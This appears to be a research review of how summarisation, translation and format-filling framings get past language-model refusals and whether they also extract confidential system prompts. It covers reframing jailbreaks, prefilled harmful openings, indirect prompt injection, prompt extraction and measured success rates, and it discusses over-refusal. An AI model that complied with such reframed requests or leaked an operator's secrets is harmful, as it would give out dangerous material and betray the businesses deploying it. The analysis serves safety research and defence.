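# Formatting and summarisation requests as a way around AI content safety, and whether they also expose confidential information

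## Harmful content and confidential information: two things a model is asked to protect

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies turn these models into chat assistants and expect them to maintain both content safety and confidentiality. Content safety means not producing harmful material, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent, no matter who asks. Confidentiality means keeping information in the model's context (the text it processes as it answers) from people who aren't entitled to it, even if the information is harmless in itself, such as the price a shop pays its supplier.

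Users have found many jailbreaks, which are requests that get around a model's content safety. Some jailbreaks state the forbidden subject openly and change only the task framing, the kind of work the request is presented as. A model that refuses to write a text may still summarise it, translate it or put it in a table. Summarising, translating, transcribing and reformatting are transformation tasks, meaning work on text that already exists. Format compliance means putting output into a required structure, such as a table, a multiple-choice answer or the machine-readable notation JSON. People also try these framings on confidential text, and any attempt to make a model reveal or send out confidential information from its context is a disclosure attack. Whether a model with good refusals also protects a business's secrets depends on why these framings work, though a business that buys such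 a model may assume that it does.

### How a model learns to answer, and then to refuse

Training starts with an enormous body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes one openly documented collection, Dolma, which contains three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 85.3% of the data coming from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. By learning to predict the next token, a model picks up a great deal of chemistry, law and programming, including things its developers would rather it did not repeat. At this stage it is a base model, which only completes text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

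Developers turn the model into an assistant in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it requests paired with good answers and adjust it to make each token of those answers more probable. In preference training, they train it to favour the better of two answers to the same request. The model learns to refuse in the same two stages. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a fine-tuning mix of ordinary pairs and harmful prompts paired with refusals. It cites work from 2023 in which refusals made up only about 5% of the data and the trained model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. For the preference stage, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes pairs that rank a safe answer to a harmful prompt above an unsafe one, and a useful answer to a harmless prompt above a needless refusal.

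*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that base models almost never refuse harmful requests but do so reliably after instruction tuning. The same tuning increased over-refusal, which is refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers therefore train against both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, in which the safety data mixed direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless look-alikes. In each round, the developers trained a model, generated prompts it failed on, and added those prompts to the next round's data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning set.

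In the Beam procedure, the developers gave a written safety policy to the model that produced the example answers, then removed the policy from the examples before training on them. The finished model therefore has to follow the policy without seeing it. This is a sensible way to teach content safety, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in every conversation. Confidentiality is harder to teach this way, because the developer can't know the supplier prices of a shop that will sign up next year. Training can teach a general habit of discretion, but the model has to work out from its context what is secret and whom to keep it from.

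### What the context holds, and who put it there

Much of what a business wants to keep private is in the system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer places in the model's context and that users usually don't see. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) describes such a service as a function that passes the user's query *q* to the model with a secret prompt *p* and returns LM(*p*, *q*). Many products consist of a publicly available model and a prompt, so anyone who obtains the prompt can more or less copy the product. Some people also sell prompts on marketplaces.

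Terms vary a little. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses "system" for messages from OpenAI itself and "developer" for instructions from whoever builds the application. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Quoted passages, web pages and tool output have no authority unless OpenAI, the developer or the user grants it. This version dates from October 2025. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

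The model has to learn to follow the ranking because all of this text reaches it as one long sequence. Some models get special markers between the developer's text and the user's, while for others, Zhang and colleagues note, the service simply joins the two strings. Either way, a model can mistake text it was only supposed to process for an instruction to follow, an error called instruction/data confusion. Attackers exploit this error through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model will read while doing a task for someone else.

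Sensitive material can get into an answer from three sources, and the danger of a summary depends on which one. If the material comes from the model's own knowledge, as when someone asks for a synthesis route, the user gets information they didn't have, and the route is as useful in a table as in prose.

If the user supplied the text, a summary gives them little that they did not already have. But the model may add information from its own knowledge by filling gaps or correcting mistakes, however the request is labelled. A good translation can also make a harmful text available to people who could not read the original, even though the person who asked for it learned nothing.

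If an operator or a third party put the text in the context, the user may never have seen it, in which case a summary discloses the information to someone new. A more faithful summary makes this leak worse, even though faithfulness is what makes a summary of the user's own text safe.

### A leaflet and a price list

A moderator at a video site might paste a reported leaflet from a violent extremist group into an assistant and ask for a short summary of whom it addresses, what it urges and whether it threatens anybody. The request falls under OpenAI's content rule, which forbids material that praises, endorses or aids violent extremist agendas, but permits factual discussion of them and, within limits, the transformation of text a user has supplied. The summary harms hardly anyone, because the moderator already has the leaflet, and a refusal would only keep it online for longer. People outside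 the conversation would be at risk if the assistant wrote a more effective leaflet.

The model therefore has to recognise that the user supplied the text and that a summary describes the leaflet's appeal without making that appeal itself. It also has to add nothing that was not in the leaflet. It cannot verify that the user is a moderator, but it hardly needs to for a bare summary, because an extremist who pasted in the same leaflet would gain almost nothing from the summary.

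Suppose a garden furniture shop runs an assistant on its website. The system prompt contains the returns policy, some advice on tone, and a note that the shop pays its supplier £84 for a bench it sells at £140, included to show how far the assistant may discount the bench. A customer asks the assistant to put its instructions into a table.

Those instructions contain nothing a content filter would flag, but the confidentiality rule applies to them. OpenAI wants models to keep developers' messages private by default, whether quoted, paraphrased or restructured. It compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and answers from it without handing it over. Disclosing the instructions harms the shop, whose customer now bargains up from £84, and perhaps the supplier, whose other buyers may hear of the price.

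To protect confidential information, a model would also have to notice different things. It would have to recognise that a table of its instructions is a copy of them, and that the person asking for it is not the person who wrote them. It would also have to work out which contents it can pass on. Customers are welcome to know the returns policy, for example, so refusing to discuss anything in the prompt would be a poor answer too. In an example from OpenAI, a single message contains both kinds of information. Customers may learn that refunds need approval from an in-store associate, but not that the assistant has been told to sound sympathetic.

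Who is asking hardly matters in the moderator's case, but it decides the shop's case. If the owner had asked for the table, or a customer had pasted in their own price list, there would be nothing to protect, even though the request could be worded identically. A model that bases its response on the type of task or how alarming the text looks can get the shop's case right only by luck.

### How researchers count successes

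The usual measure of a jailbreak or a disclosure attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome, as the study in question defines it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version like this:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

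Here *n* is the number of harmful requests, *K* the number of attempts allowed on each, *y* the model's response to request *q* on a given attempt, and *J* the judge, normally another program, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A request counts as a success if at least one of its *K* attempts succeeds.

Both *K* and *J* can change the figure substantially. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that scores 1% with a single attempt therefore scores about 60% with ninety.

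The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against two models from 2023, Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and one from 2025, Qwen3-8B. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. Under a keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock phrase of refusal as a success, this attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A stricter judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a published rubric that gives a response the score (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2)/8, where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. Counting scores above 0.5 as successes, the attack succeeded in only 4 of the 150 cases (2.7%). When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, probably because the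 model took translation to be the task. A translated request is plainly not a harmful answer, but the stricter figure is still open to some doubt because nobody had checked that particular judge against human labels.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that studies seldom state their criteria for success, and gives an example in which two systems have measured success rates of 46% and 60% only because the judge scores them with different accuracy. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that in long conversations a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful pieces earlier, and that judges use different thresholds for success. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges against human labels. On a set of 330 responses with outright refusals removed, human annotators agreed with only 64.7% of the successes reported by JailbreakBench's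 widely used judge.

Judges can also disagree about transformation tasks. One judge in Mu's comparison, JailbreakRadar, requires a response to add something of substance beyond repeating the prompt. Another, HarmBench's classifier, receives the response and a description of the harmful behaviour, but not the text the user pasted in. A faithful summary of the moderator's leaflet could therefore count as a successful jailbreak under HarmBench's classifier but not under JailbreakRadar. When a study reports that summarising defeats a model's refusals, it helps to know whether its judge could distinguish the user's text from what the model added.

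Disclosure attacks need a different kind of judge, because harmfulness is irrelevant to them. Zhang and colleagues count a system prompt as extracted if every sentence of it appears in the attacker's reconstruction or, by a looser test, if the longest sequence of tokens common to both, in order but not necessarily adjacent, covers at least 90% of the prompt. These tests are more objective than a rating of harm, provided the researchers know the true prompt. They suit the theft of whole prompts, but would miss the shop's worst case, a table in which one row gives the supplier's price.

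### The question in testable form

A 40% success rate against content refusals measures something different from a 40% success rate against a secret prompt, so comparing the two rates directly tells us little. It is easier to compare how much the framing changes the success rate in each case. To measure this, a researcher keeps the underlying material fixed and changes only the task framing. For harmful content, the researcher makes a harmful request directly, then rephrases it as a request for a summary or a table. For confidential information, the researcher plants a dummy secret in the context, asks for it outright, and then asks for it through the same framings.

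In *The Framing Gap*, a study of instructions hidden in web pages, Rahman and Kim (2026) use a scoring rule that would also suit direct requests. They run each trial with a clean page and with a poisoned one, and count a success only if the model leaks the secret in the poisoned run but not in the clean run. For direct requests, the same rule would count a success only if the reframed question extracts the secret and the plain question doesn't. This would exclude models that reveal their system prompt to anyone who asks, since that is a confidentiality problem the framing did not cause.

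If a framing raises the success rates for obtaining both harmful content and confidential information, it weakens both protections, but not necessarily for the same reason. The rates could rise together from separate causes. For example, training may have tied refusals too closely to the wording of direct requests, while the model may leak secrets by failing to distinguish whose text it is putting into a table. If the cause is shared, the framings that work best against a given model's refusals should also work best at extracting secrets from that model, and a change to the model that fixes one weakness should partly fix the other.

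## Explanations for why the task changes the answer

Researchers and developers have offered at least five explanations for why a model that refuses a direct request may comply when the same request is framed as writing a summary or filling in a form. Some of these explanations overlap, and several can be true of the same model, but they lead to quite different expectations about whether a model will also reveal confidential information.

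### Uneven training

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, gave harmful documents to Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and found that it summarised them much more often than it translated them. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that studies such tasks.) They suspect the difference arises because two stages of training used different kinds of data.

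In the first of these stages, developers teach a model to follow instructions, often with collections such as FLAN, which turns older research datasets into requests to summarise an article, translate a sentence or judge the mood of a review. This gives the model a lot of practice at working on supplied text, some of it long. Safety training comes later and uses different data. The safety datasets that Fu and colleagues reviewed all came from chat or question answering, where the model learns to decline harmful questions of a line or two. Few examples pair a harmful document with a request to summarise it. A model trained this way has strong habits of refusing harmful questions and of completing tasks on documents, and a request to summarise a harmful document looks more like a document task than a harmful question.

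Fu and colleagues call this speculation. They couldn't measure the balance between the two habits directly, so they ran two indirect tests. In one, Llama 2 processed long harmful documents more often than short ones on most tasks, which fits the idea that safety training covered mainly short texts. But long documents might get through for other reasons, such as alarming phrases making up a smaller part of the text. In the other test, the model processed harmful documents more often after it had summarised a harmless one and judged its sentiment. Fu and colleagues read this as a bias towards usefulness that persists once it has started. It could equally be a tendency to continue whatever pattern the conversation has set.

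Llama 2's refusal rates are a bigger problem for the idea that practice at a task makes a model more compliant. Fu and colleagues say that instruction-following data includes both translation and summarising, yet Llama 2 refused translation more than any other task. Restoring the capital letters in a text was among the tasks it refused least, even though they suspect that this task rarely appears in such data. The safety data may have contained translation requests, but Fu and colleagues did not count them.

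This explanation may also fit older models better than newer ones. The safety data for Beam, from 2026, covered a wider range of requests than the question-and-answer sets of 2022 and 2023. Still, a developer could test the explanation by adding refusals of harmful summarising requests to the training data and seeing whether the gap between tasks closes.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

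Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already proposed a more general account in *Jailbroken* (2023), which describes two ways safety training can fail. They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims usually agree. An attacker looks for a request on which they conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking another habit that training has made very strong.

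Format requirements easily conflict with a model's training to refuse harmful requests. If an application requires a completed JSON form, a polite refusal in prose is an invalid answer, so a model trained heavily to produce valid JSON is pushed towards filling in the form. Whether it does depends on which tendency is stronger in that case.

Wei and colleagues called the other failure mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it can handle kinds of text in which it hasn't been taught to refuse, such as encoded text or a language that is rare on the web. Uneven training is more or less a special case of this, in which safety training covers some tasks less well than others.

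To test the account, Wei and colleagues built new attacks from these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from 2023. The new attacks worked better than the improvised jailbreaks circulating at the time. This is decent evidence that the ideas are useful to an attacker, but weaker evidence about causes, because competing objectives can be used to explain almost any result. If the model fills in the harmful form, one can say that its habit of following instructions was stronger, and if it refuses, that its safety habit was stronger, but nobody can measure the strength of either habit beforehand.

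The two explanations predict different results when the output format allows a refusal, for instance by including a field for stating that the model cannot answer. If competing objectives are the cause, this should bring back many of the refusals, because a refusal is now valid output. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, it should make little difference, because the model has not learned to associate the request with refusing.

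With confidential information, the conflict is usually between two instructions. The shop's system prompt tells the model to keep the supplier's price private, and the customer tells it to produce a complete table. OpenAI ranks developers above users, which is supposed to settle such cases, but a model still has to recognise that following the second instruction would break the first.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

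Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training makes a difference. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is a product over the answer's *T* tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, and found that most of the difference on harmful answers was in the first few tokens, although safety training could in principle change the probability of every token.

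Suppose, as an extreme case, that safety training changed only the probabilities of the first *k* tokens. After those tokens, the safety-trained model would continue exactly as the base model would. It would go on to refuse if the response began with an apology, because refusals usually follow apologies in such text, and it would go on to help if the response began with a helpful answer. Qi and colleagues tested both cases. Base models produced far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started the response with a refusal, and safety-trained models produced more when the researchers started it with the opening of a harmful answer.

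Safety training might mostly change how a model begins its answer, because most training examples of refusal refuse from the first word. Once a model has learned to begin a refusal, the later words need little adjustment. Few examples start to comply and then stop.

A required format can take up the opening words of an answer, where a refusal would have gone. An answer that has to begin with a bracket and a field name, or with the letter of a multiple-choice option, can't begin with an apology. Once the format no longer dictates the wording, the model is past the opening words, where safety training had most of its effect.

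This explanation works much less well for summarising, because a request for a summary usually leaves the opening free and the model can still begin with a refusal. The same is true of translating, so the position of the refusal can't explain why Llama 2 treats the two tasks differently. Qi and colleagues also tested fairly small models from 2023 and 2024. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, and might decide to refuse before they reach the prescribed opening.

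The same explanation could apply to confidential information with little change. A model that refuses to reveal its system prompt presumably begins with the same sort of apology as one that refuses to explain a poison, and a prescribed opening would replace the apology in both cases. But Qi and colleagues studied harmful requests, so further testing would be needed to show that refusals to disclose are equally shallow.

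### Mistaking text for instructions

Instruction/data confusion is a familiar problem in security. OpenAI advises developers to put text from outside sources in specially marked blocks or a structured notation, because it may otherwise be "extremely difficult" for the model to tell that text from the developer's own instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a spam filter has to classify a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to any language model reading it that it is certainly not spam. The correct answer is that it is spam. In another example, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues, but the last line of the article is a request to search the user's email and forward anything found. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd request and act on it only if the user confirms.

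OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, told models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. The Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* quotes this rule in full and expresses a wish to be able to switch it off for some uses. There are good reasons to want that, since OpenAI itself expects a coding assistant to follow the instruction files in a user's project, at least when they are relevant to the task. Formatting rules alone therefore cannot settle which text a model should obey, and the model has to use some judgement.

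A model could let harmful content through if it confuses the text it is given with the task it is asked to do. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a passage that contains a harmful question. A confused model answers the question instead of just translating it. It may do so even if it would have refused the same question asked directly, because the request looked like translation.

The same mistake can also cause over-refusal. A model asked whether a violent question sounds angry or calm may refuse as if the user had asked the violent question. The explanation therefore allows for errors in both directions without showing which is more likely. It also explains little about the most common case, a faithful summary of a harmful document, because there the model has done what the user asked and has not mistaken anything for an instruction. OpenAI's text is also poor evidence of why models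 sometimes behave differently from how they should, because it is guidance on how they ought to behave.

Confusion between data and instructions best explains disclosure attacks in which the attacker is absent from the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions placed in text it should only process, so this confusion is almost the definition of the failure. When a customer asks a shop's assistant for a table of its instructions, any confusion is the reverse, with the model treating instructions it should follow as text to process. Marking outside text more clearly would not prevent this.

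### Compliance by design

Developers wanted some of this behaviour. OpenAI's first Model Spec made an exception for transformation tasks, saying the assistant should "never refuse" to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explained that researchers and trainers would use the document as guidelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training. The policy could plausibly lead to the behaviour this way, since trainers who follow the guidelines would prefer an answer that does the requested translation, and the model would learn to translate.

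In the same announcement, OpenAI accepted that framing a request differently will sometimes get a user an answer that a direct request would not. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it may tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, and a thief can read that list too. OpenAI called this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI used the same example and admitted that the situation is "not ideal".

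OpenAI narrowed the exception in February 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the new version bars a model from producing prohibited content, even by transforming something the user supplied, but allows it to transform restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the chapter containing these limits covers all the reasons for which the company intended its models to refuse. By that standard, a model that won't translate a restricted text the user has pasted in isn't behaving as OpenAI intended.

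In the October 2025 version, OpenAI put only sexual content involving minors in the prohibited class. Restricted content included sensitive personal data and information hazards, such as detailed steps for making a weapon. A model was allowed to translate, summarise, classify, encode or reformat restricted text if the user had pasted or uploaded it. It was not allowed to fill in missing parts, correct instructions meant to do harm, or fetch a text from a link or title. OpenAI reasoned that the user already had the material, that ordinary software can do many of these tasks, and that content moderators need them done.

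Elsewhere in the same document, disallowed content still counts as disallowed when it is in another language or in cipher. A translated set of weapon instructions may therefore be a serious violation or permitted, depending on where the original came from. A model that learns to comply with translation requests but not to check the source could produce disallowed content.

OpenAI has since put more weight on judgement, within limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained that the company wants models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by source, rather than judge each instruction by its social good. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and said that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz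 found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" and noted a new warning against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The October 2025 wording on transformation may no longer be current.

#### Text that belongs to somebody else

The exemption applies to text the user supplies, but users can supply text they don't own. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the necessary rights, since its terms of use forbid them from violating other people's rights. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, and refusing counts as a violation, even though the phone numbers belong to people who have no say in the conversation. OpenAI relies on measures outside the model, such as monitoring and blocking particular requests, to address abuse of this freedom.

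The exemption covers other people's text if the user supplies it, but not text that reached the model another way, such as a developer's system prompt or an email that a tool fetched. Even if such text counted as supplied by the user, the exemption would lift only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, and the rule against revealing privileged information would still apply.

Under that rule, a model may normally tell users what it is, which tools it has and when its training data ends. It should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. If a user asks whether the instructions contain a particular word, it should decline to answer whether or not they do. When even a refusal would reveal something, OpenAI permits the model to lie as a last resort, but only if a higher-ranking instruction has explicitly marked the information as confidential or the user is plainly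 acting in bad faith. OpenAI also notes that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information may contain some of that information, so one passage in the context can need both kinds of protection.

Offering a summary can comply with one of OpenAI's rules but break another. In an example about copyright, a user asks for the full text of a children's book, and the model refuses but offers a summary of the plot. This is acceptable because the summary leaves out most of what the author is entitled to sell. Summarising a confidential system prompt would be a leak, since the gist is often the valuable part. A model that learned from copyright cases that it can always offer a summary could therefore reveal secrets.

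Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the Model Spec is the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October 2026 changes widened the difference. The text Anthropic released in January 2026 relies on Claude's judgement where OpenAI uses its transformation rule. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh, among other things, how likely harm is and how much its help adds to what people could get anyway. Either approach would probably allow a summary of the moderator's leaflet. OpenAI's rule of October 2025 might allow a fluent translation of a rare weapons manual, but Anthropic's approach might not, because the translation adds a lot for readers who don't know the original language.

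The two companies are closer on confidentiality. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a system prompt and wants it to treat instructions in a shared document as information. But its honesty standard almost rules out the lie that OpenAI allows as a last resort.

#### How far policy explains behaviour

A published policy is evidence of what a company wants, but models often do something else. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published specifications, reports significant gaps. OpenAI's policy also cannot have shaped Llama 2, which Meta released the year before the first Model Spec appeared. Meta may have wanted something similar, but that would need separate evidence.

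Transformation rules were also never meant to cover the many cases where the model has no text to transform, such as when a user supplies an empty form and a dangerous topic and the model fills in the form from its own knowledge. Design can explain why a model summarises a pasted extremist leaflet, but not why it writes weapon instructions because the user asked for them in a table.

### What counts as a failure

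If compliance is partly intended, some of what researchers report as successful attacks may be correct behaviour. Fu and colleagues treat it as a safety failure when a model carries out a task, including translation, on one of their harmful documents. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) take the opposite view in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, a study of the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They count a refusal to translate a harmful sentence as over-refusal. For example, they regard a French translation of a question about making a toxic gas at home as legitimate work on sensitive text, and they say the same about judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone.

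They object to rephrasing. They think a model should refuse to make an argument for bombing civilian infrastructure more persuasive, because the rewriting is itself the harm. OpenAI has a similar but slightly different rule, which allows a model to paraphrase and correct grammar but not to improve a harmful plan.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the material. Maskey and colleagues mostly used short sentences, many of them questions or instructions. Fu and colleagues used long passages obtained by jailbreaking models, so their documents contain answers. Translating a full answer about toxic gas might teach someone chemistry, while translating only the question would not, so it is consistent to want the question translated and the answer refused.

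There is still a disagreement of principle about what makes a response wrong. Fu and colleagues judge a response by whether the model agreed to process a harmful document, Maskey and colleagues mainly by the task, and OpenAI by the source of the text and what the model added. Under OpenAI's rule of October 2025, a model could have translated most of Fu and colleagues' documents for a user who pasted them in and showed no sign of harmful intent. Training a model to refuse those translations would improve its score by Fu and colleagues' standard and worsen it by OpenAI's.

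OpenAI's test seems the most useful of these for judging a single conversation, because it is based on whether anybody came away with harmful material they did not already have. However, it allows translation too readily. The finding about tasks does not depend on this test. When a model summarises a document but refuses to translate it, the task has changed the response, whichever response was right.

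Secrets leave much less room for this kind of dispute. If the customer is not entitled to the supplier's price, a table that contains it is a failure, even if the model added nothing and tabulating is harmless. Researchers can still disagree about who is entitled to what, and they still need to count needless refusals.

### What each explanation predicts for secrets

Fu, Wei, Qi and their colleagues developed their accounts to explain harmful content, so applying them to disclosure attacks is an extrapolation. The accounts differ on whether protections against harmful content and disclosure should fail together. Competing objectives, and refusals that depend on the first few words, would weaken both protections because neither mechanism depends on what the model is refusing to do. Uneven training and mismatched generalisation could produce similar failures from separate gaps in the training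 data, one in the examples about harm and one in the examples about confidentiality. In that case, adding examples to fill one gap would not fix the other.

The instruction/data confusion explanation predicts serious leaks, mostly through documents planted by outsiders. The compliance-by-design explanation predicts that a model that has properly learned OpenAI's rule will summarise the moderator's leaflet but withhold the shop's price list. If the model has learned to comply with summarising requests but not to check whose text it is, it will hand over both.

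| Explanation | What it predicts for disclosure attacks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven training | Requests to summarise, translate or tabulate a secret succeed where a plain question fails, because developers trained discretion mainly on plain questions | The gap remains after developers add such requests to the training on confidentiality |
| Competing objectives | Success rises as the request insists more on complete output, and falls if the format leaves room to decline | Room to decline makes no difference |
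| Mismatched generalisation | Success is highest in languages and notations that are rare in training on confidentiality | Familiar forms leak as much as rare ones |
| Refusals that depend on the first few words | A prescribed opening extracts secrets, while a request for a free-form summary does little better than a plain question | Free-form summaries extract as much as prescribed openings |
| Instruction/data confusion | Instructions hidden in documents extract secrets, while a user's own request for a table gains little | Clear marking of outside text as data leaves the success rate unchanged |
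| Compliance by design | The model transforms the user's text and withholds the developer's, with leaks where it cannot tell whose text it has | Leaks are just as common when the context makes plain whose text it is |

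## Experiments that keep the material fixed and change the task

A matched comparison can show whether the task changes a model's answer, whatever the reason. Fu and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of this kind. They needed harmful documents that safety-trained models would be reluctant to handle, so they took the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, and used an automated attack to make Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B answer them. After discarding text in other languages and text that mostly repeated itself, they had 6,985 documents.

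Llama 2 received each document under eight conditions. In seven, the document came with an instruction: summarise it in three sentences, translate it from English into Chinese, answer a question about it, judge its sentiment, name its topic, write its next sentence, or restore its capital letters. In the eighth, it came alone. Llama 2-7B processed 26.0% of the documents when asked to summarise them and 7.7% when asked to translate. The other conditions fell in between, from 8.7% for writing the next sentence to 18.9% for judging sentiment. The larger Llama 2-13B summarised 28.5% and translated 10.5%.

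Llama 2-7B therefore still refused about three summaries in four, and it refused the other tasks even more often. The choice of document mattered about as much as the choice of task. The model summarised 17.4% of the 1,000 most toxic documents and translated 2.3% of them. It summarised 39.0% of the 1,000 least toxic documents and translated 19.0%.

Refusal rates did not match how harmful the outputs were. Fu and colleagues scored summaries, translations and recapitalised texts as the most harmful, which makes sense because they keep most of the original. Yet Llama 2-7B restored the capitals in 16.0% of the documents, about twice the share it translated. It processed 11.6% of the documents when they came with no request, and refused them more often when asked to translate them.

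Fu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock English phrases, a method that can be very inaccurate. But some of the likely errors would have narrowed the gap between the two tasks, because a refusal written in Chinese would count as a translation, and an English summary containing one of the phrases would count as a refusal. The pattern also held when they averaged over five wordings of each instruction.

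The gap between summarising and translating held up less well on Google's Gemini Pro. Fu and colleagues gave it 100 of the documents, one after another in a single long chat, and it summarised 28 and translated 4. When they opened a new chat for each document, Gemini summarised 42 and translated 39, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the long chat, every refusal stayed in the context and may have made the next one more likely. The evidence that models summarise documents they won't translate therefore comes almost entirely from Llama 2.

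### Asking for a summary first

Earlier answers can also make a model more compliant. Fu and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B to summarise each document and then, in the same conversation, to translate it. Asking for the summary first raised the share it translated from 7.7% to 29.2%, and from 2.3% to 21.0% among the most toxic documents. On 1,000 long harmful answers from BeaverTails, a separate dataset, asking for a summary first raised the share from 7.7% to 32.8%, and asking for a summary and then a sentiment judgement raised it to 50.7%.

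Making two requests does not by itself explain this carry-over. When the researchers asked for a translation first, a second request to translate the BeaverTails texts succeeded only 8.6% of the time, and the model answered questions about 18.4% of them instead of its usual 30.4%.

The results for sentiment fit poorly with Fu and colleagues' idea of a bias towards usefulness that persists once it has started. After a request for a summary, Llama 2-7B judged the sentiment of 75.2% of the full set of documents, up from 18.9%. But it normally agrees to summarise only 26.0%. If it refused the first request at its usual rate, it judged the sentiment of at least 49% of the documents straight after refusing to summarise them, so it can't have been continuing a habit of compliance in those cases. A model that has just called a text unacceptable may simply be more likely to add that the sentiment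 is negative, which is hardly a failure of content safety.

The effect was also much smaller in Llama 2-13B, where a request for a summary raised the translation rate from 10.5% to 15.7%. For most tasks, the effect went in the same direction in both models but differed in size, although Fu and colleagues describe the two models' results as essentially identical.

### Long documents

Fu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on three sets of 1,000 BeaverTails texts: the longest, the shortest and a random selection. The model processed long harmful texts more readily than short ones, except when the task was restoring capitals or writing the next sentence. However, the long and short sets contained different texts, which could have differed in much besides length.

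Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested the effect of length separately from content. They cut 94 hateful texts to about 100 tokens each, lengthened them by repeating the same passage, and asked six models to translate them. Extra length considerably raised the share of harmful responses only in Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3, and only near the longest input they could take. The increase was up to 8 percentage points for Llama 2 and 21 for Llama 3. In the other four models, the share fell slightly, mostly because the repetition confused them.

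Diluting the harmful text had a larger effect. Chu and colleagues kept the input at about 1,000 tokens and varied how much of it was harmful. GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful translations 32 percentage points more often when a tenth of the input was harmful than when all of it was, and Llama 2 did so 34 points more often. Dilution may therefore partly explain why long documents get past safeguards, but it can't fully explain Fu and colleagues' result if their long texts were harmful throughout.

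### A direct request against four other framings

Fu and colleagues did not test direct requests for the same harmful material. They had chosen prompts that safety-trained models normally refuse, so they could assume a low compliance rate without measuring it. Failure-First, a project that collects attacks on AI models and runs them on many systems, published a comparison in 2026 that includes direct requests. The project put the same harmful content into five kinds of prompt and tested them on four open-weight models: Devstral Small 2 (24B) and Ministral 3 (14B) from Mistral, Gemma 3 (27B) from Google and Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) from NVIDIA.

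| Task framing | Full or partial compliance | 95% interval | Full compliance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to generate | 22.5% | 12–38% | 5.0% |
| Transcription | 90.0% | 77–96% | 77.5% |
| Translation | 95.0% | 84–99% | 87.5% |
| Summarising | 95.0% | 84–99% | 85.0% |
| Filling in a required format | 100.0% | 91–100% | 100.0% |

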